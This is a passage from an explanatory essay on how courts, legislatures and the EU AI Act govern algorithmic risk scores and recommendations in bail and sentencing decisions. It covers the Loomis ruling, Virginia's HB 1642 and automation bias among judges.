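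The same guide lets judges consider the scores at a detention hearing, as long as the scores don't determine the outcome. California Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2020), written for a different tool, also allows judges to consider the score when the law permits detention. Under APPR's guidance, a judge deciding whether to detain someone may see a score of 6 for new arrests but not the words "detention recommended". Courts can ignore this guidance because APPR can't enforce it.

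This resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal to give advice only some of the time, although APPR chose where to withhold it for legal reasons rather than by studying judges' mistakes. It also makes some of the evidence out of date, because the Dane County trial tested a printout that could recommend cash bail, a design the tool's managers now discourage.

### Who should set the recommendation

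APPR wants local policymakers and community members to write the matrix, based on their values and the services available. This is practical because recommending supervision is useless in a county that can't provide it. But a local team that includes judges can easily write the judges' existing habits into the matrix. In Kentucky, a cut-off near 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, so it probably would have changed very little.

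A legislature can ask for a change in current practice, but it then has to get judges to cooperate. The legislature could sensibly set the cut-off for lenient bail, since that expresses a trade-off for the whole state, and let counties choose the conditions. Whoever sets the cut-off should publish it, along with the misconduct rates of released people who scored above and below it, so that voters can see the trade-off. The company or foundation that builds the tool has the weakest claim to set the cut-off, because nobody elected it and its statistics can't measure how bad a needless detention is.

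### Wisconsin's limits on risk scores

The best-known American ruling on these tools, in the case of Eric Loomis, concerns a score rather than a recommendation. Prosecutors charged Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He pleaded no contest to stealing a car and guilty to fleeing an officer, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its charts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that the report also contained a warning against using the scores to determine how severe a sentence should be.

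Eric Loomis argued that the sentencing judge's use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's secrecy kept him from challenging its validity and partly because it took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected that argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* on 13 July 2016. It held that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Judges should also explain that the score was only one of many factors. Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the ruling but wrote separately that judges must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record.

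Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, doubted that this would work. In a ProPublica article republished as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, he said that, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely. He seems to be right. If a judge is undecided between probation and prison and chooses prison because of a high score, the score has determined the sentence, however many other factors the judge lists. The warnings the court required may not help much either, since warnings didn't change lay people's decisions in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment.

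*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts. It also does not settle how much weight a judge may give an explicit recommendation that a legislature has put in a statute.

### Virginia's shrinking bill

Virginia passed a law on AI tools in criminal justice in 2025, and its main requirement became weaker at each stage. WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) reports that the sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on tools he said were often biased and opaque.

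The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) originally would have required documented human oversight, with a record of each recommendation or prediction and the reason for accepting, modifying or rejecting it. Legislators dropped the record-keeping requirement before passing the bill. The version they sent to the governor, the Virginia General Assembly's *HB 1642* (2025), banned only decisions made "solely on the basis of" a tool's recommendation or prediction.

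The governor then proposed changes, and the House agreed by 96 votes to 0, according to BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025). The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025), became law on 2 April 2025. It says that nobody may make these decisions "without the involvement of a human decision-maker", and that defendants can challenge the use of a tool in any way the law already permits. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) still had this wording in June 2026.

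The law defines an AI tool as any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. This definition seems broad enough to include Virginia's own pretrial and sentencing tools, and it covers scores and recommendations alike.

The three versions differ in how they would treat a judge who diverts everyone with a tick on the form and reads nothing else. The final law allows this because a human was involved. The version that legislators first passed would have forbidden it, though a defendant would have struggled to prove it. Only Hayes's original bill would have made the judge write down a reason for agreeing with the tool, which would also have made judges less likely to follow the recommendation by default.

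### The European Union's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act goes further than Virginia's law. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance classifies AI tools that estimate reoffending for criminal courts as high-risk. Because these tools profile people, they can't be exempted. The Act also bans predicting crime solely from someone's profile. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime.

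The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the oversight rules for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article mentions this danger particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions.

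These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as law enforcement and the administration of justice, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Tools already in use by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. For tools intended for public authorities, though, the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets a compliance deadline of 2 August 2030.

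The European Commission's guidance, *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, distinguishes between sorting information and recommending a decision. A system that only sorts incoming claims by type can be exempt from the high-risk duties. If it also recommends whether the court should admit a claim, it usually can't be exempt, even if court staff review the recommendation, because the recommendation is too close to the final decision. The distinction doesn't affect tools that predict reoffending, because they are high-risk even if they only produce a score.

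*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much responsibility on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, the company that sells the tool can explain automation bias in the manual, but it can't change a workload that leaves a judge only five minutes per case.

### Is it enough that a human decides?

Requiring a human to decide would have changed nothing in Kentucky in 2011, because judges already made every bail decision in Albright's study. The recommendation still changed many of those decisions.

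Such a rule prevents a court from leaving decisions entirely to a tool, which is valuable when the decision is to jail someone. But it may also block automation that helps defendants. For example, Virginia might not be able to copy Kentucky's automatic release programme for minor charges, unless a jail officer's signature counts as human involvement.

Courts that worry about over-reliance could ask judges to make a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation, or to give a reason in every case. But these measures would reduce the influence of good recommendations as well as bad ones, and a legislature that adopted recommendations to change judges' decisions would undermine its own policy by requiring them. Calling judges' reliance excessive also assumes that they would decide better with less influence from the tool, which is often doubtful.

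A more selective rule would let judges override the recommendation freely but require them to name a fact that the score leaves out. A judge could cite a defendant's threat against a witness, but not "flight risk", which was enough in Kentucky, because flight risk is part of what the score is supposed to measure. Courts could then check which of these reasons predict misconduct among released defendants with the same score, and tell judges which ones don't.
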